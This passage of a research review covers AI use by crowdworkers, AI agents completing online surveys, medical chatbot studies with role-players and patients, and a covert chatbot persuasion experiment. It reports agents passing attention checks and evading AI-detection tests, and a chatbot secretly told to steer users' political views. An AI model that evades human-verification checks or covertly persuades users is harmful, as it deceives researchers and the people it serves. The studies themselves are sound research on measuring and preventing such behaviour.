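Most of the workers (68.4%) had used AI help on at least one submission. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so even workers who rarely used AI would have done so at least once. Only 13.5% had AI help with 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 workers with the most AI-assisted submissions, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the total. The published percentages imply that even these 21 had AI help with only about 5.5% of their submissions.

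Assistance was usually brief. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT a single message. In the rest, the messages typically spanned less than a third of the time spent on the study. Workers also got help with more than written answers, which matters because studies of misleading output mostly collect ratings and choices. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 52% involved knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. About 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements, even though a chatbot has no access to a worker's own views.

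The 1% figure could be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers also used another chatbot, and help from Gemini or Claude would not appear in their ChatGPT histories. Workers who got help from ChatGPT may also have been less willing to share their histories, although those who declined used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The figure could also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably get help more often than the roughly one-third of Prolific workers who use it less.

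Even if the average rate of AI assistance is 1%, the rate in a particular study may be much higher. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. An experiment that asks factual questions, pays a bonus for correct answers and includes a 15-minute conversation gives workers more reason to look things up than most studies do.

Workers' own reports are a poor substitute for these records. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 other workers, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help with a Prolific study. The researchers gave another 1,996 people lists of statements and asked only how many were true, so that nobody had to say which ones. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and comparing the average counts with and without it gave an estimate of 14.2%. Yet if 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have had help with a study, at least 43% of all workers have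 had such help. The donors may have been unusually active, which would explain part of the gap, and the rest is probably due to workers forgetting or denying that they used AI.

### Why other estimates are higher

Published rates of AI use among panel members reach 35% on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. Much of the variation comes from the task, the platform, and whether researchers counted AI-assisted answers or people who used AI.

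For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 161 Prolific workers in 2023 to summarise scientific abstracts, a task they chose because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They trained a program to tell chatbot summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed, and it attributed about a third of the new summaries to AI. That is a fair estimate for summarising, but few studies ask for so much tedious writing.

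*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reported a similar figure, 34%, but this is the share of Prolific participants who said they had ever used AI to help with an open-ended question. It counts a worker who did so once the same as one who does it daily. Fewer than 10% said they did it very frequently, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024).

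Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on each of two platforms. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. That was 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The 8% on Prolific was only four people, so the true rate there could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the accounts may have belonged to the same operators.

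Keystroke logs give firmer evidence because they show whether a participant could have typed the answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports such checks on 928 people in three Prolific studies. About 9% submitted text they had apparently not typed, despite measures to deter AI use.

| Source | Rate | What the rate measures |
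|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1% | Submissions to Prolific studies of all kinds |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | 8% | People in one short survey with open questions |
| Asher and colleagues | about 9% | People in three Prolific studies |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 33–35% | Summaries of scientific abstracts |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | 34% | People who had ever had help with an open question |
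| Xu and Malkin, MTurk | 83.7% | People in the same short survey |

Copying and pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people also copy text to look up a word or save their own answer. The 45% is therefore best read as an upper limit on AI use for that page.

### The dispute over AI agents

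Much of the alarm about online panels concerns AI agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent from a commercial language model and gave it an invented age, education and political outlook for each survey. It passed nearly every standard attention check and usually declined tasks that few humans could do, such as reciting the American constitution. Each survey cost a few cents to complete. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person. In a later letter, Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued that contamination was already real and substantial, citing typing speed and pasting on one platform.

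Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this argument treats three problems as one: people who get help with their answers, agents that complete a single survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a platform and take studies without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated only an agent completing surveys. To hold an account on Prolific, it would also have to build a credible history and pass checks on its device and behaviour. The critics add that Westwood and Frederick apparently did not apply routine quality checks before reporting their rate, and did not publish enough detail for others to assess it.

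*PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the five critics' reply in May 2026, and they posted it online. Two of the five declare ties to Prolific. Andrew Gordon, who led the ten-platform comparison of data quality, is an employee, and David Rothschild is a former adviser. These ties are a reason for caution, but both men also co-wrote the summarising study, which produced one of the highest estimates of AI assistance on Prolific.

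The critics' complaint that Westwood withheld the code seems overstated. According to a draft of the article, the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and Westwood held back only the scripts that submit answers to a survey, to prevent misuse. But other researchers would need something like those scripts to test whether the agent could avoid removal from a real platform. Westwood also generated most of the answers outside the survey website, so the experiments are better evidence of an agent's ability to answer questions than of its chances of getting into a panel.

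Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, surveyed 211 people in person, to be sure they were human, and checked which tests for AI wrongly flagged them. Five of the 12 tests worked well. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five, while every fully automatic agent whose designer did not know the tests failed at least one. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on a Cint marketplace, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on MTurk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the in-person group.

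These rates include people as well as agents, because the tests detect odd typing and pasting, which a person copying a chatbot's answer can also produce. This may be why the rate on MTurk is so far above the 11% to 16% that Gordon and colleagues attributed to agents there. They attributed at most 1% to agents elsewhere. MTurk stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026, so its problems now matter mainly for interpreting older studies.

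One expert who knew the tests built an agent that evaded them every time, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. A fraudster would need an agent as cheap as Westwood's and as hard to detect as this one. Cheaper models could make that possible, so a low rate on a good platform in 2026 may not hold in 2028.

### What assistance does to the result

An experiment with some assisted answers measures a weighted average. If a is the share of answers that are AI-assisted, then

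observed effect = (1 − a) × effect on people answering alone + a × effect on assisted answers

Suppose an AI output raises acceptance of a false claim by 25 percentage points among panel members who answer alone. Suppose the rest ask a chatbot whether the claim is true and submit its verdict, which is the same whatever they have read. The output then has no effect on their answers. If 1% of panel members use a chatbot this way, researchers will measure an effect of 24.75 points, and the difference is too small for any ordinary study to detect. If 9% do, the measured effect falls to 22.75 points, and if 30% do, it falls to 17.5.

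So far the arithmetic is the same as for careless answers, but chatbot use can also make the measured effect too large. A participant may paste in the misleading output along with the question, and the chatbot may repeat the false claim. This repetition is more likely when the chatbot is the same model that wrote the output, or has learned the same mistake. Suppose assisted answers accept the claim 10% of the time in the control condition and 70% of the time after the output, an effect of 60 points. If 30% of answers are assisted, the observed effect is 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 60 = 35.5 points.

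The groups may also get help at different rates. If 30% of the control group, having been told nothing, look up the claim and correctly reject it, acceptance in that group falls from 30% to 21%. The other group has already read an answer and looks nothing up, so its acceptance stays at 55%, and the effect appears to be 34 points instead of 25. If instead 30% of the output's readers find it odd and check it, while the control group guesses, acceptance after the output falls to 38.5% and the effect appears to be 8.5 points. In both cases 15% of all answers are assisted, so knowing the overall rate isn't enough to correct the result.

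Published estimates differ on the direction of the bias. Simulations by Asher and colleagues showed that the level of undetected AI assistance they found could shrink effects by 10% and increase the number of participants needed by up to 30%. Sehgal and colleagues give the example of an effect that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations with 10% assistance, which matches the formula's result if assisted answers show no effect (0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36).

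Westwood and Frederick, by contrast, projected that a 4.4% rate of AI assistance would inflate an effect by 2.3 percentage points. If assisted answers were simply mixed in with people's own, the effect on assisted answers would have to be about 52 points larger than the effect on people (2.3 / 0.044) to cause that much inflation. That could happen if chatbots nearly always gave the answer the researchers hoped for. Westwood's agent showed some tendency to do this. In a well-known experiment on support for war, it usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers fitted the hypothesis better than people's had. In a test of misleading output, such an agent might report being misled because the set-up suggests that people will be. But a 52-point difference is a strong assumption, and at the 1% average rate it would add only about half a point.

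Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found a distortion in real data when they asked whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk participants rated it as more acceptable than the in-person group did (2.33 against 0.86). When they removed everyone who had failed a test for AI, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. However, people who use AI in surveys probably approve of it, so a difference on this question was almost inevitable. Answers about vaccines or drug interactions might shift much less.

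It is also unclear whether people who get help do so on every question. Asher and colleagues found that participants who apparently had help outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations but gave less consistent answers to questionnaires. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

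Platform differences could explain much of that result, though. According to the paper's percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms that already differed in quality. If Xu and Malkin are still right about the clicking, a panel member who gave a polished written answer may have rated the false claim at random.

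### What reduces it

Workers currently risk little by getting help from AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data, about the same share as for unassisted ones. They also paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions that came up for payment where the instructions visible in the chat explicitly prohibited AI.

Asking people directly not to use AI seems to help. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on 720 workers who were summarising abstracts. The estimated rate of AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions, and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. A gentler request to summarise in their own words made no significant difference. In the 25-point example, if assisted answers show no effect, the drop from 27.6% to 15.9% would raise the observed effect from 18.1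 to 21.0 points, still four points short of 25.

Other results are less certain. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, but this could be chance. Prolific has reported that clear reminders can cut assisted answers by more than 60%, and WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* repeats that figure. Prolific sells the service being assessed, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

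Asking participants not to use AI also makes some AI agents less likely to complete a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey, wording the prompt several different ways. When the survey didn't include a request to avoid AI, Claude's agent finished 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's finished 21. When it did, Claude's agent finished none and Perplexity's finished seven. Gemini's agent refused every time, with or without the request. A fraudster could use an agent that is less likely to refuse, but the request adds only one sentence to a survey's instructions.

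Making AI harder to use can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for 51 people on MTurk, at least 27.5% still seemed to have used AI, and 29% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Veselovsky and colleagues found a milder problem. Workers whom they asked directly not to use AI kept fewer of the important terms in their summaries, even when they appeared to have written the summaries themselves. Simpler instructions may work better. Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the 34% estimate, told Zulkey that many participants who use AI do so when they find the instructions unclear.

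AI use is harder to detect in studies of misleading output than in surveys with open-ended questions, because a participant can ask a chatbot about a claim and then answer by moving a slider, which leaves no pasted text to detect. Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open-ended questions. Researchers can record when people leave the survey page, but Xu and Malkin found that this missed many suspected AI users and flagged many people who were not suspected.

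Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated answers, and 28 of them took unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. In the summarising study, people who admitted using AI were 22% faster.

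Because so few workers account for most assistance, platforms could do more than individual researchers can. Removing the top 5% of users from Sehgal and colleagues' data cuts the rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. That calculation relies on hindsight, whereas a platform would have to identify such workers from their earlier studies.

People who have seen the output may consult a chatbot because they doubt what they read. Excluding them for this would remove the most careful readers and make the output look more misleading than it is. Dropping people who fail a late attention check creates the same kind of bias. It is safer to exclude people for getting help with questions they answered before seeing the output, and to report the results with and without those who consulted a chatbot afterward.

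### Panel members who use AI every day

In Sehgal and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents used ChatGPT at least daily, or about half of its weekly users. Such frequent use is probably more common among Prolific's workers than among adults in general, because the workers are relatively young and used to working online. A proper comparison would ask both groups the same question in the same month, since AI use changes quickly. A product's target users can also differ from the public. A coding assistant's customers may use AI more than the panel does, while a hospital's older patients may use it much less.

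This difference matters more if experience with AI makes people harder to mislead. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot had less influence on frequent users of AI. The difference was about a sixth of the overall effect in the first experiment, so a panel of frequent users could understate the danger to other people by roughly that much. But the chatbot had more influence on people who trusted AI more, by a similar amount. People who use chatbots a lot may do so because they trust them, so the effects of experience and trust could largely cancel out. Frequent users may also have resisted for some unrelated reason, since the experiments did not assign anyone to use AI more.

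Random assignment avoids that problem. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people after some of them had learned how chatbots work. The participants were 274 American adults on Prolific. About half took a 15-minute interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training, predicting the next word of a text, imitating model answers and choosing the response that would earn a higher reward. The others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a charitable donation, one tried to get money without stating a cause, and one recommended hotels.

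The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself fell by less. In the video group, 32.4% of those who met the chatbot soliciting money agreed to pay, and a 42% cut in the odds would lower that to about 22%.

Experience with AI before the study had no detectable effect on persuasion. For each step up the experience scale, the odds of being persuaded were multiplied by 0.98 (confidence interval 0.77 to 1.25). Self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no significant difference either. The intervals are wide enough to include both a modest decrease and a modest increase in persuasion, so these results don't contradict the much larger conspiracy experiments.

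The tutorial also raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. The tutorial included examples of manipulative messages and showed how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details, so it may instead have protected people by helping them recognise those tactics or by putting them on guard. If so, years of ordinary chatbot use would not necessarily provide the same protection, and a questionnaire about AI knowledge would be a poor way to match a panel to its target users.

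The experiment also did not measure false beliefs. The researchers recorded whether participants agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel, and participants knew that no real money would change hands. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the honest request for charity. A person who becomes harder to persuade in general will believe fewer false claims, but may also reject true ones. To find out whether training makes people harder to mislead, researchers would have to show them both true and false claims and measure the squared error of their beliefs about each.

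### Target users who check with another chatbot

Researchers usually treat panel members' use of chatbots as contamination, but many of the people the panel is meant to represent can use them too. For example, a student who doubts an AI tutor's explanation can paste it into a different chatbot within seconds. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, asks when AI use should count as a normal part of how people answer, and argues that researchers must first specify whether they are studying a person thinking alone or a person thinking with AI.

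The two can give quite different results. Suppose that an output has a 25-point effect on people who read it alone, that a share v of the target users check it with another chatbot, and that the check removes the effect in a share s of those cases. If checking does nothing in the remaining cases, then

effect on target users = 25 × (1 − v × s)

If 40% of them check and the second chatbot corrects them 70% of the time, the effect is 18 points. Results from a panel that obeyed a ban on AI would overstate this effect by more than a third. If the second chatbot shares most of the first one's mistakes and corrects only 20% of the cases, the effect is 23 points, and the ban hardly changes the result. The formula leaves out people who check a true statement and come away with a false belief. Including them would make the effect larger.

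Lifting the ban does not by itself make the panel representative. Crowdworkers may consult a chatbot to finish sooner or earn a bonus, whereas patients may do so because an answer frightened them. Crowdworkers and patients may also use different products. Researchers can control for some of this by building a second chatbot into the study, giving a random half of the panel access to it, and recording what people ask. The half without access shows how the output affects people who read it without a second chatbot, as a clinician would if their hospital blocks outside chatbots. The half with access is closer to the student's situation, if its members check about as often as students do.

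## Paid role-play compared with real patients and everyday use

Because researchers cannot give participants an illness, many studies of medical chatbots ask crowdworkers to read a written case, often called a *vignette*, and act as though the symptoms were their own. Political studies do something similar when they pay people to discuss a policy that few of them would ever raise with a chatbot. In both cases, participants see the chatbot's output outside the circumstances in which people would normally come across it.

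### What a role-player lacks

A role-player knows the symptoms only from a doctor's written description. A patient has to decide which sensations to mention and may leave out the one that matters. But the patient can answer questions that the description doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after a fatty meal, while the role-player has to guess. Role-play can therefore make it easier or harder for a chatbot to find out what is wrong.

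Patients also have beliefs about their own bodies before they ask. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a bleed in the brain that the headache is probably a migraine, and the person's odds of migraine triple. A role-player who started at 50% moves to 75%, while a patient who has had many migraines and started at 90% moves to 96%. The false claim raises the squared error by 0.31 for the role-player but only 0.12 for the patient, so by this measure a panel would overstate how much the answer misleads patients. But if both would go to hospital unless they were at least 95% sure of a migraine, only the patient would stay at home.

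Fear can make patients too ready to believe good news, but it can also make them fixate on the worst disease the chatbot mentions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) cites research in which web searches increased people's anxiety by prominently displaying severe or unlikely conditions. A crowdworker who is only imagining an illness has much less reason to react either way.

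Patients also usually have more time than panel members to ask someone else, and they learn more as the symptom fades or gets worse. This corrects some false beliefs, but a person with a bleed in the brain may not have enough time for that.

### Ten written cases

The Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) is a careful example of paid role-play. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific in late summer and autumn 2024, balancing each group to resemble the national population. Participants received a flat £2.25 and worked through up to two of ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain.

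Three doctors wrote the cases and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

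Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Bean and colleagues also gave the cases directly to the models.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it had the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
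| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), though these figures imply that it still did so in fewer than half of its answers.

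The choice of care did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and were much better at naming conditions than at choosing care.

All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would too.

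### False beliefs and lost information

Most of the evidence in these results points to poor communication rather than to the chatbots misleading people. The average rate at which a relevant condition was mentioned fell by about 26 percentage points, from 94.9% to 68.6%, when the model had to get its information from a participant. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more than half of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

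The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's replies could be. One participant seems to have held back details on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers describe the problem as a failure of communication between person and machine, not simply a lack of medical knowledge.

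The chatbots sometimes gave dangerous advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all symptoms of the bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told the participant who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care. It told the other, who left that out, to lie down in a dark room, and a person who believed that reply would have been badly misled. In two other conversations, the chatbot began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

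Participants may also have picked up false beliefs from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants named at the end, 38.7% were on it, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. To show that the chatbots were responsible for the wrong conditions, researchers would need to count those in the control group's answers too. The main score does not penalize wrong conditions, so an answer with one relevant condition and three irrelevant ones counts as correct.

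The control group had search engines and official health advice, so the comparison shows that the chatbots were less useful than those sources for identifying a condition. It cannot show whether people would have been better off with no help, and the researchers did not ask participants for a diagnosis before the conversation. On the more consequential question of where to seek care, there is no sign that the chatbots misled people more than their usual sources did.

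Participants who used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, but they were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, so their opinions would not have revealed their poorer performance.

Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit the risk to participants and to give every group comparable problems. They acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of deciding what to do about life-threatening symptoms, and suggest moving towards more realistic tests once chatbots succeed with written cases. This order makes sense for protecting patients, but it means evidence from real patients comes last. Written cases are also more practical because researchers know the right answer from the start, whereas with real patients they may have to wait weeks for a diagnosis.

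Replacing the role-players with software would not solve the problem. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. It also did well on different cases than people did.

### Written cases and patients' own words

Earlier research on symptom checkers, apps that ask about symptoms and suggest what to do, raised the same concern about written cases. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* warns that patients may describe their complaints less reliably and more ambiguously than a tester who copies them from a clearly written case. If so, tests with written cases overstate how accurate the apps are in real use.

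*The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared the standard cases that clinicians write with cases from websites where people describe their symptoms to get professional advice. Lay people, symptom checkers and language models were all more accurate on the patients' own descriptions, with odds of a correct answer 1.52 to 2.00 times as high. Their mistakes were also more likely to be on the side of caution. The clinicians' cases may have been harder, so this does not prove that patients describe symptoms better than doctors do. But the ranking of the best apps and models also changed, so a hospital that chose a chatbot by its score on standard cases might choose the wrong one.

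People also write differently for a chatbot than for a doctor. Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 participants to write simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgent the case was, and averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for the doctor.

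The difference is about 27 characters, or roughly five words, but the researchers consider it large enough to matter. Five words can hold an important detail, such as "it came on very suddenly". The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, which is a modest reason to think that role-play captures it. But those participants were still writing for a study, not seeking treatment. The reports were also one-way messages, and a chatbot that asks good questions might recover the missing details.

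The researchers suggest that people give machines less detail because they expect a standard answer that ignores their individual circumstances. They also mention privacy concerns and doubts about a chatbot's ability to diagnose. Any of these could affect patients more than a panel. A crowdworker describing an imaginary illness has no medical secrets to protect, whereas a patient may not want to tell a chatbot about heavy drinking or a sexually transmitted infection. The chatbot's advice could then be misleading because of that omission, which role-play would be unlikely to reproduce.

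### What studies of real patients measure

Until recently there was very little evidence from people using language models for their own symptoms. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review of decisions about where to seek care, found four studies of language models, none of which had let patients enter their own symptoms. Of the four studies of lay people's judgement, only one had asked participants about their own symptoms.

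In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited people with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic to discuss their complaint with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, up to five days before the visit. One hundred patients completed a conversation. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers, invited corrections and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. Eight weeks after the visit, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%.

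That is well above the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the Oxford chatbots mentioned a relevant condition, but the comparison is weak evidence about how patients differ from role-players. AMIE used a newer model and conducted a structured interview instead of waiting for the user to volunteer details. The patients were also a selected group, since the study excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and known pregnancies, and required participants to use a computer instead of a phone. These real patients were also paid, and the clinic raised the payment from $25 to $50 when it struggled to recruit.

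The study did not test whether AMIE left anyone with a false belief. A doctor watched every conversation and was ready to stop it if it became unsafe, which never happened. Right afterwards, the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors AMIE had made. This was right for the patients, but it would have removed any false beliefs before the questionnaire. Researchers could measure such beliefs by asking the patient one or two questions after the conversation, before the doctor corrects anything.

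The study also had no control group. All the patients were going to see a clinician within days, so a false belief would have had less time to do harm than in someone using a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor.

Other studies of patients mostly record their opinions of the output. In *Supporting primary care through symptom checking artificial intelligence*, Italian patients used a symptom checker around a visit to their general practitioner. Fewer than 5% said they were dissatisfied with it, yet the practitioners judged that its result conflicted with their own assessment in 49% of cases. The practitioners may not always have been right, but patients' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether a doctor would agree with the tool.

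Patients' trust may also depend on what is at stake. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated answers to messages from people with cancer. For messages asking for general information, the patients judged the answer untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in about 22% of ratings, whether a physician or the chatbot had written it. For messages about medical decisions, the figure was 49% for the chatbot and 7% for the physicians. The patients also found the chatbot's answers about decisions much less complete, so they may have been responding to worse answers and not only to the stakes.

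Making a text clearer does not necessarily change how much readers trust it. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients found AI summaries of scan reports much easier to understand than the originals and about equally trustworthy. This helps patients if the summary is accurate, but if it contains an error, those who could not have followed the original will understand the false statement and have no more reason to doubt it.

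### What patients say about their own use

Surveys reach people who have used AI with no researcher watching. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms and then surveyed 546 others. Many interviewees had used it to judge how serious a problem was before deciding what to do, or to prepare for an appointment. In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported better judgement of their symptoms, more participation in consultations and more trust in their doctors.

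This is encouraging, but the survey could not identify people who had been misled without knowing it. It measured good judgement by whether respondents said AI had helped them to stay calm, worry less about minor symptoms and recognise when they needed a doctor. Someone whom a chatbot had falsely reassured could score highly on all three. The survey also included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, which excluded anyone who had stayed away for that whole period because a chatbot said there was no need to go. These respondents also came from an online survey panel, so they may not be typical patients even though they had real symptoms.

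Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, surveyed 115 people who had a rare disease or had a child with one. Respondents had consulted an average of seven health professionals before getting the right diagnosis, and 37% had waited at least three years. Such people may know more about the condition than most doctors, and a crowdworker cannot acquire that knowledge from a one-page case.

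About 55% of the 115 respondents had used AI in connection with the disease, and 32% of all respondents said it had influenced their medical decisions. Although 62% were at least moderately concerned about its accuracy, 90 had not discussed information from AI with a clinician. At most 52 of those 90 had never used AI, so at least 38 of the 63 users (60%) had not discussed it with a clinician. Being able to ask a professional does not protect these patients from misleading answers if they don't ask.

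Only seven respondents (6%) reported harm. They could report only harm they had noticed, so anyone who still believed a false answer would have had no reason to report it. The respondents were also unusually well educated (three-quarters had a university degree) and had volunteered unpaid through patient organisations.

No study appears to have given the same misleading output to patients with a condition and to a panel imagining that condition, then compared what the two groups reported believing. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the wider literature, helps explain this gap. Of the 14 studies it found on communication between patients and doctors, 11 evaluated the chatbot's text rather than its effect on readers. The evidence therefore does not establish whether role-play overstates or understates how often medical chatbots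 mislead patients.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The evidence is better for politics, where researchers have compared an arranged conversation with ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the users into three groups.

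For the next eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against 1,422 users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The instructions were to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs or taxes. The other users had the same chatbot without these instructions. During the final survey, one group of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. All other participants had a conversation about autumn.

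Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that the covert argument often failed to reach people. By the end, 40% of the users in that group had never seen the chatbot mention basic income. The share would have been higher still if the researchers had not added a news story and suggested topics after five weeks to encourage conversations about the economy. The effect on a whole group depends on both reach and strength:

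effect on everyone in the group = share reached × effect on those reached

The instructions raised the share of people who saw an argument against their own view by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.034). Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and the argument's weaker effect on the people it reached accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

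| Type of exposure | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert, everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| Covert, people who met an argument | 0.068 |
| Covert, people who met an argument and had discussed a suitable topic within a day of the survey | 0.14 |
| One open conversation in the final survey | 0.36 |
| One open conversation in an earlier Prolific study | 0.56 or 0.82, depending on the model |

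Several things besides the setting could explain the weaker effect. The covert chatbot usually added a sentence or two to a conversation about something else, with a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants in the open conversation had to discuss the policy, and they answered the attitude questions immediately before and after, whereas people in the covert group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier. The third row of the table suggests that this delay mattered, although people who happened to discuss a suitable topic just before the survey may differ from the rest.

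The open conversation also made its purpose obvious. Participants rated its chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than the control group's on whether it was trying to persuade them, compared with a difference of 0.13 for the covert chatbot. Some may have changed their answers partly because they could guess what the researchers expected, while others may have resisted for the same reason, so it is hard to know how much this affected the result.

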